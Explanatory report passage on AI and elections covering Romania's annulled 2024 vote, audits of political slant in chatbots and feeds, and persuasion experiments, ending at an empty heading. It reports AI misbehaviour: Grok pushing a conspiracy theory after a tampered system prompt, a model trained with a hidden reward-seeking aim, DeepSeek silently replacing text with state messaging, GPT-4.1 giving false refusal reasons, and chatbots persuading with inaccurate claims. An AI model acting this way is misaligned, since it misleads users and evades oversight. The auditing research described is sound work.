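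The highest grades have risen over time. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), none of the first five operations OpenAI exposed scored above 2. In October 2026 the Iranian operation received a 4 and the Russian one a 5. Operators may have become more skilful, but the Russians had also described their successes to ChatGPT, and OpenAI learned from this where to look for an impact it might otherwise have missed. The grades were also high partly because the false stories had prompted fact-checks and official denials.

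OpenAI's published cases also have a selection bias. They include only operators who used OpenAI's models, did something that gave them away and interested the company enough for it to publish the case. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians' use of AI as a shortcut "helped get them caught". Operators who run open-weight models on their own computers leave no conversations for a provider to read.

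OpenAI's February 2026 report illustrates how much one provider can miss. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert operation against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The reports also described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models, many of them Chinese. OpenAI found online activity consistent with some of these tactics, but it learned about the wider effort only because the user asked ChatGPT to edit the reports.

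## What evidence led Romania to annul its 2024 presidential vote?

Ten days after the first round of Romania's presidential election, the president published intelligence reports on a suspected covert intervention. Levin often had to wait decades for such files. The reports described a TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had unexpectedly won the round. Two days after their publication, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) calls the ruling unprecedented in European constitutional history.

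### Twelve days

Georgescu came first in the vote on 24 November 2024 with 22.94%, or more than two million votes, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu v. Romania*. On 28 November the Supreme Council of National Defence discussed the intelligence reports and announced that cyberattacks had targeted the election and that TikTok had given one candidate preferential treatment. Meanwhile, a losing candidate had complained to the Constitutional Court, which ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December.

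President Klaus Iohannis declassified the reports on 4 December. On 6 December the court took up the matter on its own initiative and unanimously annulled the whole election. By then, Romanians abroad were already voting in the second round, according to International IDEA's *Romania* (2024).

### The 25,000 accounts

The best-known number in the case is the 25,000 TikTok accounts that the Romanian Intelligence Service, the country's domestic intelligence agency, described in *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024). The service said these accounts formed a network directly associated with Georgescu's campaign and became very active two weeks before the vote. It found that 797 of them dated back to 2016 and had done almost nothing until 11 November. It did not explain how it had identified the network.

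Part of the service's technical evidence is that the accounts did not share IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. This does not help show that the accounts were coordinated, because 25,000 unconnected supporters at home would mostly have had different addresses too. The service seems to have read it as a way of hiding the network, though the unofficial English translation is garbled here.

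The same note quotes data that TikTok gave the Romanian authorities on 28 November, which are more specific and contain much smaller numbers. Georgescu's supporters had been getting instructions through a Telegram channel on which hashtags and emojis to use, and how to alter copied videos so that TikTok would treat them as original. TikTok found 1,183 accounts that put the hashtag #CG11 on every video. Of these, 76 were new accounts that existed only to promote Georgescu, while most of the others belonged to real people who posted voluntarily. Another 83 accounts had left 2,912 comments combining his name with a particular string of emojis, and 23% of those comments came from Georgescu's official account.

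This is good evidence of coordination, but mostly among genuine supporters. Campaigns routinely tell volunteers what to post, although the advice on getting past TikTok's checks goes further.

VSquare reports that in December 2024 TikTok removed a network of 27,217 accounts that had supported Georgescu. That total was closer to the intelligence service's number. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) reports that the network also promoted AUR, a political party. The network's operators worked through a business that sells fake likes and followers, so the discovery did not reveal who the customer was.

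TikTok has also denied finding the network described in the intelligence note. bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference* quotes a report by Republicans in the US House of Representatives, which says TikTok told the authorities it had "not found, nor been presented with, any evidence" of 25,000 coordinated accounts. Both statements can be true if TikTok made the denial before it found the larger network or considers the two networks unrelated. Their similar size does not show that they are the same.

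The 27,217 accounts had 70,800 followers altogether, an average of fewer than three each, so hardly anyone would have seen their posts by following them. They could have had more influence by liking and commenting on other people's videos, if TikTok's ranking system counted this as real popularity.

### Who paid, and for whom?

The strongest evidence on money concerns Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian who had worked for cryptocurrency companies and used a TikTok account called "bogpr". The Romanian Intelligence Service estimated that he donated more than a million euros on the platform. TikTok confirmed his identity and $381,000 in payments he made in the month before the vote to users promoting Georgescu, who had declared a campaign budget of zero. TikTok viewers can buy virtual gifts for livestreamers, and *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) lists these gifts among the means of amplifying undisclosed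 political content in the campaign.

TikTok's records show who sent the money, but not whether it was his own or whether Georgescu had asked for it. The intelligence service noted that Peșchir lived better than his company's business could explain, which is a reason to investigate him but not evidence of any particular backer.

A separate campaign paid influencers, most of whom did not know whom they were helping. The Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Information Note* reports that more than 100 of them took instructions from an online marketplace and made videos about the qualities of an ideal president, with hashtags such as "balance and verticality". The videos did not name a candidate, but commenters, some apparently using fake accounts, wrote Georgescu's name underneath. The company that placed the order may have been fake, and the ministry could no longer find it.

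The ministry called this campaign "identical" to one that Russia had run in Ukraine before its invasion. In both, anonymous organisers gave small influencers a script, paid them by a fixed formula and later deleted their traces. The resemblance is weak evidence of Russian involvement, because advertisers also give influencers scripts and pay them by audience size. The campaign also did not need a state's budget. At the rate of about 400 lei per 20,000 followers, one video from each of the influencers, who had 8 million followers combined, would have cost about 160,000 lei, or some €32,000.

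The Romanian investigative site Snoop.ro later reported that the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate in the race, had paid for the influencer campaign. If so, the ministry had compared a domestic party's advertising to a Russian operation. Someone else could still have exploited the videos by adding Georgescu's name in the comments.

Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025), a polemical but detailed critique, argues that the files contain no real evidence of Russian electoral interference. That is nearly right for the two reports on the TikTok campaign. The intelligence service mentioned a network affiliated with the Russian outlet Sputnik but did not connect it to Georgescu. According to Agerpres' *Declassified documents from CSAT/Romania* (2024), other declassified material concerned a state cyber actor. But a cyberattack would not show who ran the influencers.

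This would not count as an established Russian intervention under Levin's standard for one state's claims about a rival unless a Russian source supported the claim. But such support can take decades to emerge, so its absence after two weeks is only weak evidence that Russia was not involved.

### How many voters saw it?

The figure of 8 million followers overstates how many voters followed the influencers, because it counts a person who follows five of them five times and includes people too young to vote. The Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs reported between 1,000 and 500,000 views per video. Many viewers may never have opened the comments, the only place where Georgescu's name appeared.

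The ministry also reported hundreds of millions of views, but it dated that surge to after 25 November, when the first round was over and many people may simply have been looking up the surprise winner. The ministry said it had not identified any artificial amplification on TikTok up to election day. This is hard to reconcile with the intelligence service's claim that 25,000 accounts suddenly became active two weeks before the vote, and the published reports do not explain the discrepancy.

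### Ranking and generation

The Constitutional Court of Romania's ruling, *Hotărârea nr.32 din 6 decembrie 2024* (2024), refers repeatedly to "artificial intelligence" without explaining what it had done. The intelligence service's first note and the ministry's report never mention AI-generated content, though some of the videos may have contained it. The AI system these documents describe is TikTok's feed, which ranks videos by predicting what each user will want to watch but doesn't generate them.

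The Romanian Intelligence Service accused TikTok of treating Georgescu differently from his rivals. Romanian law required campaign material to carry an identification code, and many posts promoting him had none. On 20 November the electoral authorities ordered such posts removed. Two days later TikTok confirmed that it had blocked them in Romania, but the intelligence service found campaign posts still visible on election day. TikTok had also classified posts from the supporting accounts as entertainment, so its limits on political content did not apply to them, while it heavily filtered other candidates' posts.

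If this is accurate, a labelling failure may have given Georgescu a large advantage without anyone at TikTok intending it. But the service gave no figures for how often the feed had shown each candidate. Measuring the fake accounts' effect would also require comparing the feed with one that ignored them. TikTok might be able to reconstruct such a feed from its records, but an outsider couldn't.

The judges claimed that Georgescu's exposure had reduced the other candidates' exposure in direct proportion. That would be true if the feed showed each user a fixed amount of political content. But his videos could equally have replaced football clips or recipes, and the judges cited no data on which content he displaced.

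### Did the campaign change votes?

Romania's intelligence service wrote that the TikTok campaign "managed to ensure [Georgescu's] victory in the first round". Its evidence was the polls, which had Georgescu at less than 1% at the start of November, 6.2% on 15–20 November and 10.6% on 20–21 November.

The timing fits, but it would also fit if he was gaining support for other reasons and his new supporters were posting about him. TikTok considered most of the #CG11 accounts to be real volunteers. The polls are also doubtful evidence of when his support rose. They were still 12 points too low three days before the vote, so they may have been missing his supporters for weeks.

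The two reports and the ruling contain no estimate of how many votes the campaign changed. Nobody had compared voters who saw the videos with similar voters who did not.

The campaign would have needed a much larger effect to get Georgescu into the second round than to change his opponent there. Elena Lasconi finished second with 19.18%, fewer than 3,000 votes ahead of the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu. Georgescu would have finished third only if he had lost about one in six of his voters, assuming none of them switched to a rival. But if the campaign had drawn 3,000 more votes from Ciolacu than from Lasconi, it would have decided which of them faced Georgescu.

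### The ruling and its critics

The Constitutional Court of Romania found that the campaign had violated voters' freedom to form an opinion, the candidates' equal opportunities and the rules on campaign finance. It cited the unlabelled advertising, the abuse of social media algorithms and the intelligence reports that contradicted Georgescu's declared budget of zero. The court also said that his preferential treatment had distorted the will of the voters, but it gave no evidence for this beyond the treatment itself and did not base its decision on a number of changed votes. It did not accuse any foreign state.

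*Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025), an English summary of the ruling, uses the phrase "vote rigging". This could mislead readers, because the judges meant the manipulation of voters and did not find that anyone had altered or miscounted ballots.

The case for annulment is that a state has to enforce its election rules before the winner takes office. The second round was two days away, and no researcher could have measured the campaign's effect by then. If courts required proof that a campaign changed votes, a candidate could hide every payment and rely on that being hard to prove. The judges also argued that the state has a positive duty to prevent unjustified interference, and that a new election would restore trust.

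Critics object first to the court's reversal. The security council had discussed the intelligence reports on 28 November, so they already existed when the court confirmed the result on 2 December. The president then published them, and two days later the judges annulled the vote, treating the reports' contents as established. Yet the agencies had not explained some of their central claims and contradicted each other on whether the amplification came before the vote. The annulment was also drastic because it discarded the votes of millions of people who may never have seen the campaign.

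The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, later concluded that a court may annul an election only in certain circumstances and with safeguards. Secunda TV reports that the Commission had no authority to judge the facts of the Romanian case, though Lasconi claimed it had confirmed that the annulment was abusive. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request to suspend the ruling, but it did not assess the intelligence.

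The evidence showed undeclared spending and unlabelled advertising, but not that Russia had directed the campaign or that the campaign had changed the result. The annulment is therefore defensible only if serious breaches of campaign rules justify a new election whatever their effect on the vote. People who accept that principle can still think the court needed better evidence of how serious these breaches were.

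### Two years later

Romania held the election again in May 2025, without Georgescu, whom the authorities had barred from running. Nicușor Dan won.

The European Commission opened an investigation of TikTok on 17 December 2024 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. It is examining whether TikTok did enough to stop coordinated accounts from exploiting its recommendation system, and how TikTok handled political advertising (European Commission, *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*, 2024). The Commission had already ordered TikTok to preserve relevant data, and later extended that order to the May 2025 election, according to Agerpres (2026).

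The Commission's investigation of TikTok was still open in October 2026, when a spokesman said that it was requesting large amounts of evidence from the company (DailyBusiness.ro, *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România*, 2026). TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but Hodea (2026), in *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri*, notes that the Commission has not found it guilty of anything in this case. The Commission's preliminary finding against TikTok's feed in November 2026 concerned users' mental health. Even a finding against TikTok over the election would show only that the company had managed the risks badly, because the law does not require the Commission to show that any votes changed.

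House Republicans used TikTok's denial in their February 2026 report to attack the whole account of Russian interference. A Commission spokesperson called the report's claims "completely absurd and unfounded", and President Dan objected that a single company's replies could not replace a legal assessment, as European Interest's *In a harsh response to the US* reports. Dan's objection is fair, since TikTok has an obvious interest in saying it missed nothing. But the denial still counts against the figure of 25,000 until someone publishes the evidence for that figure.

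Georgescu is now on trial for his alleged actions after the ruling. Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins* (2026) reports that he, the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others appeared before the Bucharest Court of Appeal on 9 September 2026. Prosecutors allege that Georgescu and Potra discussed a plan for people with military training to turn protests against the annulment violent. A conviction would not show who paid for the TikTok campaign or what effect it had on the vote.

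The ruling is still disputed in Romania, too. In an interview on the ruling's second anniversary, Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the Constitutional Court, called the annulment a black stain on the court's history (Novacovici and Hera, 2026, *INTERVIU Fost președinte CCR*).

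## How can a hidden political slant in a chatbot or a feed be detected?

Romania's accusation that TikTok's feed had favoured one candidate lacked figures that an audit might have produced. In an audit, the auditor sends a system controlled inputs, such as questions or the activity of test accounts, and analyses the outputs from outside to look for a slant, which is a systematic lean towards one political side measured against a stated baseline. Chatbots answer the same question differently each time, so one odd answer can't establish a slant.

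### Asking from both sides

Many audits of chatbots use paired prompts, two requests that differ only in their political side, such as "Write a leaflet for the new tram line" and "Write a leaflet against the new tram line." The auditor sends each prompt many times and scores the answers. Depending on the audit, the score may cover the answer's stance, its depth and caveats, whether the chatbot refused, which sources it cited or whether it recommended a candidate. Another AI model often does the scoring, since few auditors can afford to have people read thousands of answers.

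Suppose an auditor in Veldhaven, the invented city with the tram referendum, writes ten pairs of leaflet requests, each with one request for the tram and one against, and sends each request ten times. The chatbot writes 92 of the 100 leaflets for the tram and 80 of the 100 against it. The gap is 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2.5 to 21.5, so the chatbot appears less willing to help the tram's opponents.

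But suppose that ten of the 20 refusals on the opponents' side came from a single prompt, which asked for a leaflet about people killed by trams, and that the chatbot never refused the matching request about people killed by cars. Without this pair, the counts are 82 of 90 and 80 of 90, a gap of 2 points that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot does treat the two sides differently on road deaths, but there is little evidence that it does so on anything else. An auditor who repeats a prompt learns only about that prompt, so an audit needs many different prompts as well as many repeats.

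To audit feeds and search engines, auditors use test accounts or automated browsers instead of prompts. They might create 40 new accounts, have half follow one party's politicians and half the other's, and record what the feed recommends. Some accounts should behave identically, so that auditors can measure how much feeds differ for non-political reasons. Before the 2024 European and American elections, Damião, Almeida and colleagues used bots and proxies (servers that make a query appear to come from elsewhere) to audit four search engines and two language models (*Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, 2026).

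Auditing with test accounts works better for search engines than for feeds. Hagar (2026) notes in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* that earlier audits found fairly little personalisation in search engines, whereas platforms like TikTok are personalised throughout. A test account can imitate a real person's viewing history only roughly, so its feed may differ from what any real voter sees.

### Slanted compared with what?

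The same answers can be slanted by one standard and fair by another. Suppose a chatbot checks 50 campaign claims from each of two parties and labels 20 of Party A's claims and 10 of Party B's as false.

| Baseline | False labels expected for A and B | Verdict on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of the parties | 15 and 15 | Slanted against A |
| Public opinion (what the average voter believes) | 12 and 18 | More strongly slanted against A |
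| Factual accuracy | 20 and 10 | Not slanted |

If party A made 20 false claims and party B made 10, a chatbot that labelled 15 claims from each party as false would pass a test of equal treatment. But it would have to miss at least five of A's false claims and label at least five of B's true claims as false.

Accuracy is the best baseline for questions of fact, but somebody has to decide what the facts are, and many political questions, such as how much to tax, have no factual answer. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, point to research in which optimising models for truthfulness produced a left-leaning bias. They take this as a sign that trying to make models unbiased could make them somewhat less accurate. Another possible explanation is that whoever chose the "truthful" training examples leaned left.

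Damião and colleagues partly avoided the problem by using three baselines: polls, past elections and media attention. In Europe, search results mentioned far-right parties and politicians more often than any of the three would predict, which makes the finding harder to dismiss than one that depends on a single baseline. However, some of the pages that mentioned them may have been critical. In the American results, Google favoured topics that matter more to Republican voters and the other search engines favoured topics that matter more to Democrats, but an article about a topic such as immigration can take either side.

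An auditor can also compare a system's current answers with those it gave last month, or its answers to one user with its answers to another. This doesn't require agreement on what a neutral answer would be, but it can only show that two sets of answers differ, not which set is fair.

### The companies' own tests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. An AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether a model engaged equally with both sides. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 got 96%, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 got 95% and 94%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. The companies have since released newer models.

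The ranking is less reliable than the percentages suggest. Anthropic tested Claude with its system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation), which asked for even-handedness, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. The choice of grader also affected the scores. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92% of the pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise, but two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

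A high average can also hide a slant on particular topics. Each topic had nine pairs on average, so a model that scored 95% could have treated the two sides unequally in every pair on seven topics. The score also doesn't measure whether the uneven pairs mostly favoured one party or favoured each about equally.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. An AI grader scored each answer separately, rather than comparing two answers, from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias, such as covering only one side or presenting a political opinion as the model's own. OpenAI developed the grader using reference answers that illustrated its own standard of objectivity, so the scores depend on OpenAI's idea of a fair answer. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for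 bias than earlier models. Angrily liberal questions led to higher bias scores than angrily conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most of those responses have nothing to do with politics, so the share of political answers with signs of bias must be higher. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that the political scientist Jonathan Nagler found that 5% to 18% of queries in his collections of Grok and ChatGPT conversations were political. If 5% of ChatGPT's responses were political, OpenAI's estimate would mean that fewer than 0.2% of political responses show signs of bias. That share is still small, but a grader who reads one answer at a time may miss a slight difference in emphasis that is visible only across hundreds of answers.

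The test also left out web search. That is a serious gap for elections, because chatbots often rely on search for recent campaign news.

### Audits of the 2026 midterms

Much of the independent work on the American midterms measured accuracy instead of slant. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six chatbots in June and found that 71% of their English answers to practical voting questions were accurate and complete, but only 55% of their Spanish ones. A gap like this could make voting harder for Spanish-speaking citizens even if the chatbots' answers about the parties show no slant. Other audits combined several faults in one figure. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), Forum AI found that 90% of four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.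 A wrong date and a one-sided argument would both count as failures, so the figure can't be used to estimate slant.

*AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises an NPR test of whether five chatbots would recommend candidates in New York to three invented voters: a liberal, a conservative and an independent. All five refused at first. After further prompting, including telling them that the user was in a hurry, four gave candidate lists to both the liberal and the conservative. None gave a list to the independent. The refusals were therefore unreliable, but about equally so for the liberal and the conservative. OpenAI objected that NPR had set out to get a particular response. That is true, but testing whether a safeguard holds requires some pressure.

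Hagar measured something closer to partisan slant. He had six recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic answer five questions about the midterms, using a search tool that always returned the same ten articles for a given question. Three articles came from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones and three from right-leaning ones. The tenth promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. For the first three articles each answer cited, Hagar subtracted the number of left-leaning articles from the number of right-leaning ones and divided by the number cited. All six models leaned left, with average scores from −0.10 to −0.36. A score of −0.36 means citing about one more left-leaning than right-leaning article in every three.

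The search results were balanced, so the search engine can't have caused this lean. But the left-leaning articles may have answered the questions better, and with only five questions, a few good articles could strongly affect the result. Giving the models the same article under different publishers' names would help show whether the lean came from the publishers' names or the articles' content.

Outside the laboratory, politicians can also affect which sources chatbots use. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes research on Georgia's Senate race, where chatbots repeatedly cited the website of the Democrat, Jon Ossoff, because its policy pages were detailed and clearly labelled. In the same research, Republicans had the advantage on the economy. An auditor who only counted citations could easily mistake the effect of a well-made website for bias by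 the chatbot's provider.

### Systems that don't stay the same

Most audits describe a system at one moment. Metaxa and Engler argue that this is not enough because language models are dynamic, ephemeral, embedded and personalised.

A chatbot's answers to the same question can change because they vary by chance and because providers change models and system prompts, sometimes without announcing it. Many answers also disappear once the user has read them. If nobody asked a chatbot about a candidate in September and kept the answers, a researcher in November can't find out what it would have said. Researchers often use an API, a connection for software, and may get different answers from those voters see in the app, which has its own filters and search tools. Chatbots also increasingly adapt to what they have stored about each user.

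De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems in their audit. They ran each prompt once, tested five of the six chatbots through APIs and used no conversation history. They therefore advise treating the differences between models as indicative rather than exact.

Auditors can deal with the first two problems through longitudinal monitoring, which means repeating the same test on a schedule. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) used this method, and Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports that the models' associations between candidates and certain traits shifted over time. Abazorius (2026), in *Q&A*, describes a public dashboard that MIT researchers built to track chatbots' answers during the 2026 midterm campaign.

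### AI Watchman

The AI Watchman project monitors refusals by AI models. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues and asked models to repeat the text of each page. They chose Wikipedia because its neutral style gives a model few reasons to refuse other than the subject. The published study checked OpenAI's separate content filter every week, but it checked the language models every two weeks because a full round took about ten days. Metaxa and Engler's description of the checks as weekly is therefore accurate only for the filter.

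Overall refusal rates were low, from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, but refusals changed sharply on some subjects. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on a topic about Israel's image in the world rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 showed no such rise, but in early September its refusals in the abortion category went from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later. Texas legislators were passing a bill against abortion medication at the time.

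These percentages come from very few pages. GPT-5's rise on abortion came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Most topics had about ten pages, so the rise on Israel may have involved only about four more refusals. The project also tracked 52 categories across several models, and some would probably jump by chance even if no company had changed anything.

Dai and colleagues therefore repeated some of the abortion prompts 100 times each on GPT-4.1. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated control page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in earlier rounds. If the chance of refusal had always been 75%, the probability of three earlier rounds without a refusal would have been only 1.6% (0.25³). This supports the researchers' conclusion that refusals probably increased,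 but the evidence would be stronger if they had also run each prompt 100 times before the rise.

Dai and colleagues are much less sure what caused the changes. A decision at OpenAI, another system update or randomness may be responsible, and they say they can only speculate about a link with Texas or Gaza. Almost any week's news includes something that could be a political explanation, so a coincidence in timing is weak evidence. The models' own explanations aren't reliable either. GPT-4.1 gave length as its reason for refusing to repeat a page about the persecution of Uyghurs in China, but it repeated longer articles in more than 380 instances.

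It is also unclear which side a refusal helps. If a model won't repeat an article about Israel, users might miss criticism of the country or a defence of it. Counting refusals also misses cases where a model changes the text without refusing. When Dai and colleagues asked the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat a text about Taiwan, it produced a different one that called the island an "inalienable part of China", and their refusal rate did not include substitutions like this.

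Cost limits how much monitoring researchers can do. Dai and colleagues estimated that running their test weekly on DeepSeek and the two GPT models would cost about $11,000 to $14,000 a year. Metaxa and Engler recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times, which would raise the annual cost to roughly $170,000 to $360,000.

### Grok in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, X users noticed that Grok was bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated subjects, such as baseball. The phrase refers to a conspiracy theory that white South Africans are the victims of an organised campaign of extermination. Grok answers publicly on X when users tag it in a post, so people could compare its replies and share the strangest ones.

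xAI said in a statement on X the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the change had bypassed its review process and violated its policies. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the person responsible.

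Users found the slant within hours, but they learned its cause only because xAI investigated and published an explanation. Outsiders could not check whether the change was unauthorised.

A single reply was enough to raise suspicion, because a question about baseball should almost never lead to an answer about South African politics. Suppose the instruction had instead applied only to questions about land reform in South Africa, and had raised the share of answers favouring one side from 50% to 55%. Each answer would have looked normal. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an auditor would have needed about 1,570 answers from before the change and as many from after it, and would have had to start collecting them before anyone had a reason to be suspicious.

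Publishing system prompts makes tampering with them harder to hide, if the published version is the one in use. It doesn't help detect a slant that comes from training.

### Slants that only some users see

An audit with a blank account can also miss a slant that depends on the user. Hagar tested this by adding one sentence to the information the models had stored about the user. A sentence saying that the user was a Republican moved the first three citations 0.125 to the right on his scale, which is like replacing a left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about one answer in five. A sentence saying that the user was a Democrat had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. A control sentence about a houseplant on the user's desk had no detectable effect.

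In another memory, the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the integrity of the midterms. With this memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the article with the false or conspiratorial claim in 54% of answers, up from 24%. The three OpenAI models never cited these articles. A citation may come with a warning, so Opus did not necessarily endorse the claims. The memory combined distrust of the media with an interest in election problems, so the experiment can't show which caused the increase.

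Hagar controlled what information the models had about the user, whereas the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) used the memories ChatGPT had already stored about real people. In the last four days before the midterms, 160 volunteers in five states with competitive Senate races let a browser extension submit political questions through their own accounts. It submitted each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated each answer's slant on a seven-point scale and were not shown which answers had used memory.

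Asking twice in each setting allowed the researchers to measure how much answers ordinarily vary. They subtracted this variation from the average difference between answers with and without memory, which left an effect of about 0.1 points. Answers with memory also moved slightly towards the user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations. In these preliminary results, the difference seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, and the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. The judges found that only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright.

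Memory changed the sources in Hagar's experiment but not in real accounts. One likely reason is that Hagar stated the user's party outright, while ChatGPT may have had little information about some volunteers' politics.

These average effects are small, and measuring them does not show whether they change anyone's views. But an ordinary audit could easily miss them. If answers moved equally far left for Democrats and right for Republicans, the average across a balanced group of users would show no slant.

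A chatbot's answers can also depend on the language of the question. When Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek about Taiwan in February 2025, it refused to answer questions in Chinese, English, Spanish and French but answered those in Russian. An auditor who tested only in Russian would have missed the refusals.

A slant limited to a few topics is hard to detect because an audit may not test them. If a model were slanted on one topic in 1,000, an audit of 150 randomly chosen topics would have only a 14% chance of including a slanted one.

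### Aims hidden in training

The hardest case is a model that acquired a political aim in training and doesn't reveal it when asked. Researchers can't easily measure how well auditors find such aims in ordinary models, because nobody knows which models have them. Instead, they can train a model to have a hidden aim and ask other people to find it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a model whose aim had nothing to do with politics. They trained it to give answers that reward models (the automated scorers companies use in training) supposedly rated highly, even when this made the answers worse. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because its training documents described reward models as rating recipes with chocolate more highly.

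Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three had access to its training data and weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and all three found the aim. They searched the training data, tested the model's behaviour and used interpretability tools, which relate a model's internal activity to concepts people can understand. The fourth team, like most outside auditors, could only send prompts and read the answers, and it did not find the aim.

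Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, and the fourth team might have failed for other reasons. The exercise was also easier than a real investigation in one respect, because the teams had good reason to expect to find something. Still, the result fits Finke and Casper's experience that outputs alone can reveal a bias but not its cause.

Anthropic later gave the same model to an AI agent to investigate on its own. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), the company reported that the agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, or 42% when it combined findings from many parallel investigations. Even at the 42% rate, a search that finds nothing is only mildly reassuring. An auditor who had put the chance of a hidden aim at 10% should lower it only to about 6%, even if the method never raised a false alarm.

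## Do AI systems change political views when people do not know they are being persuaded?

Researchers use randomised experiments to test whether a chatbot's political lean changes anyone's mind, which an audit cannot show. Until recently, nearly all of these experiments studied open persuasion. Participants took a paid survey, knew they were talking to an AI and discussed a topic the researchers had chosen. Chatbots are very persuasive under those conditions. When a chatbot instead covertly made its arguments during eight weeks of ordinary use, the effect was about a tenth as large.

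### What open persuasion achieves

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the open experiments. Across three studies, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked to a chatbot and rated the statement again. The studies covered 707 issues and tested 19 models, from small open-weight models in the Qwen and Llama families to GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The last three were among the most advanced models in May 2025, but much stronger ones are now in use.

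The average persuasive conversation lasted nine minutes and moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with a control group. People who had disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and between 36% and 42% of its effect remained a month later.

The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Models told to focus on facts and evidence shifted views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model information about the user added only about 0.4 points.

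The extra claims were less reliable. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one Llama model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than before. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

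A study by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* at the same time, tested support for candidates instead of issues. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A chatbot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, similar chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The effect was smaller in the United States probably because Americans had formed firmer views of their candidates. About a third of the effect persisted after a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

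Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* lists versions of ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek and Llama among the models in the two studies. Chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that Lin's participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the persuasion was not covert.

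### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

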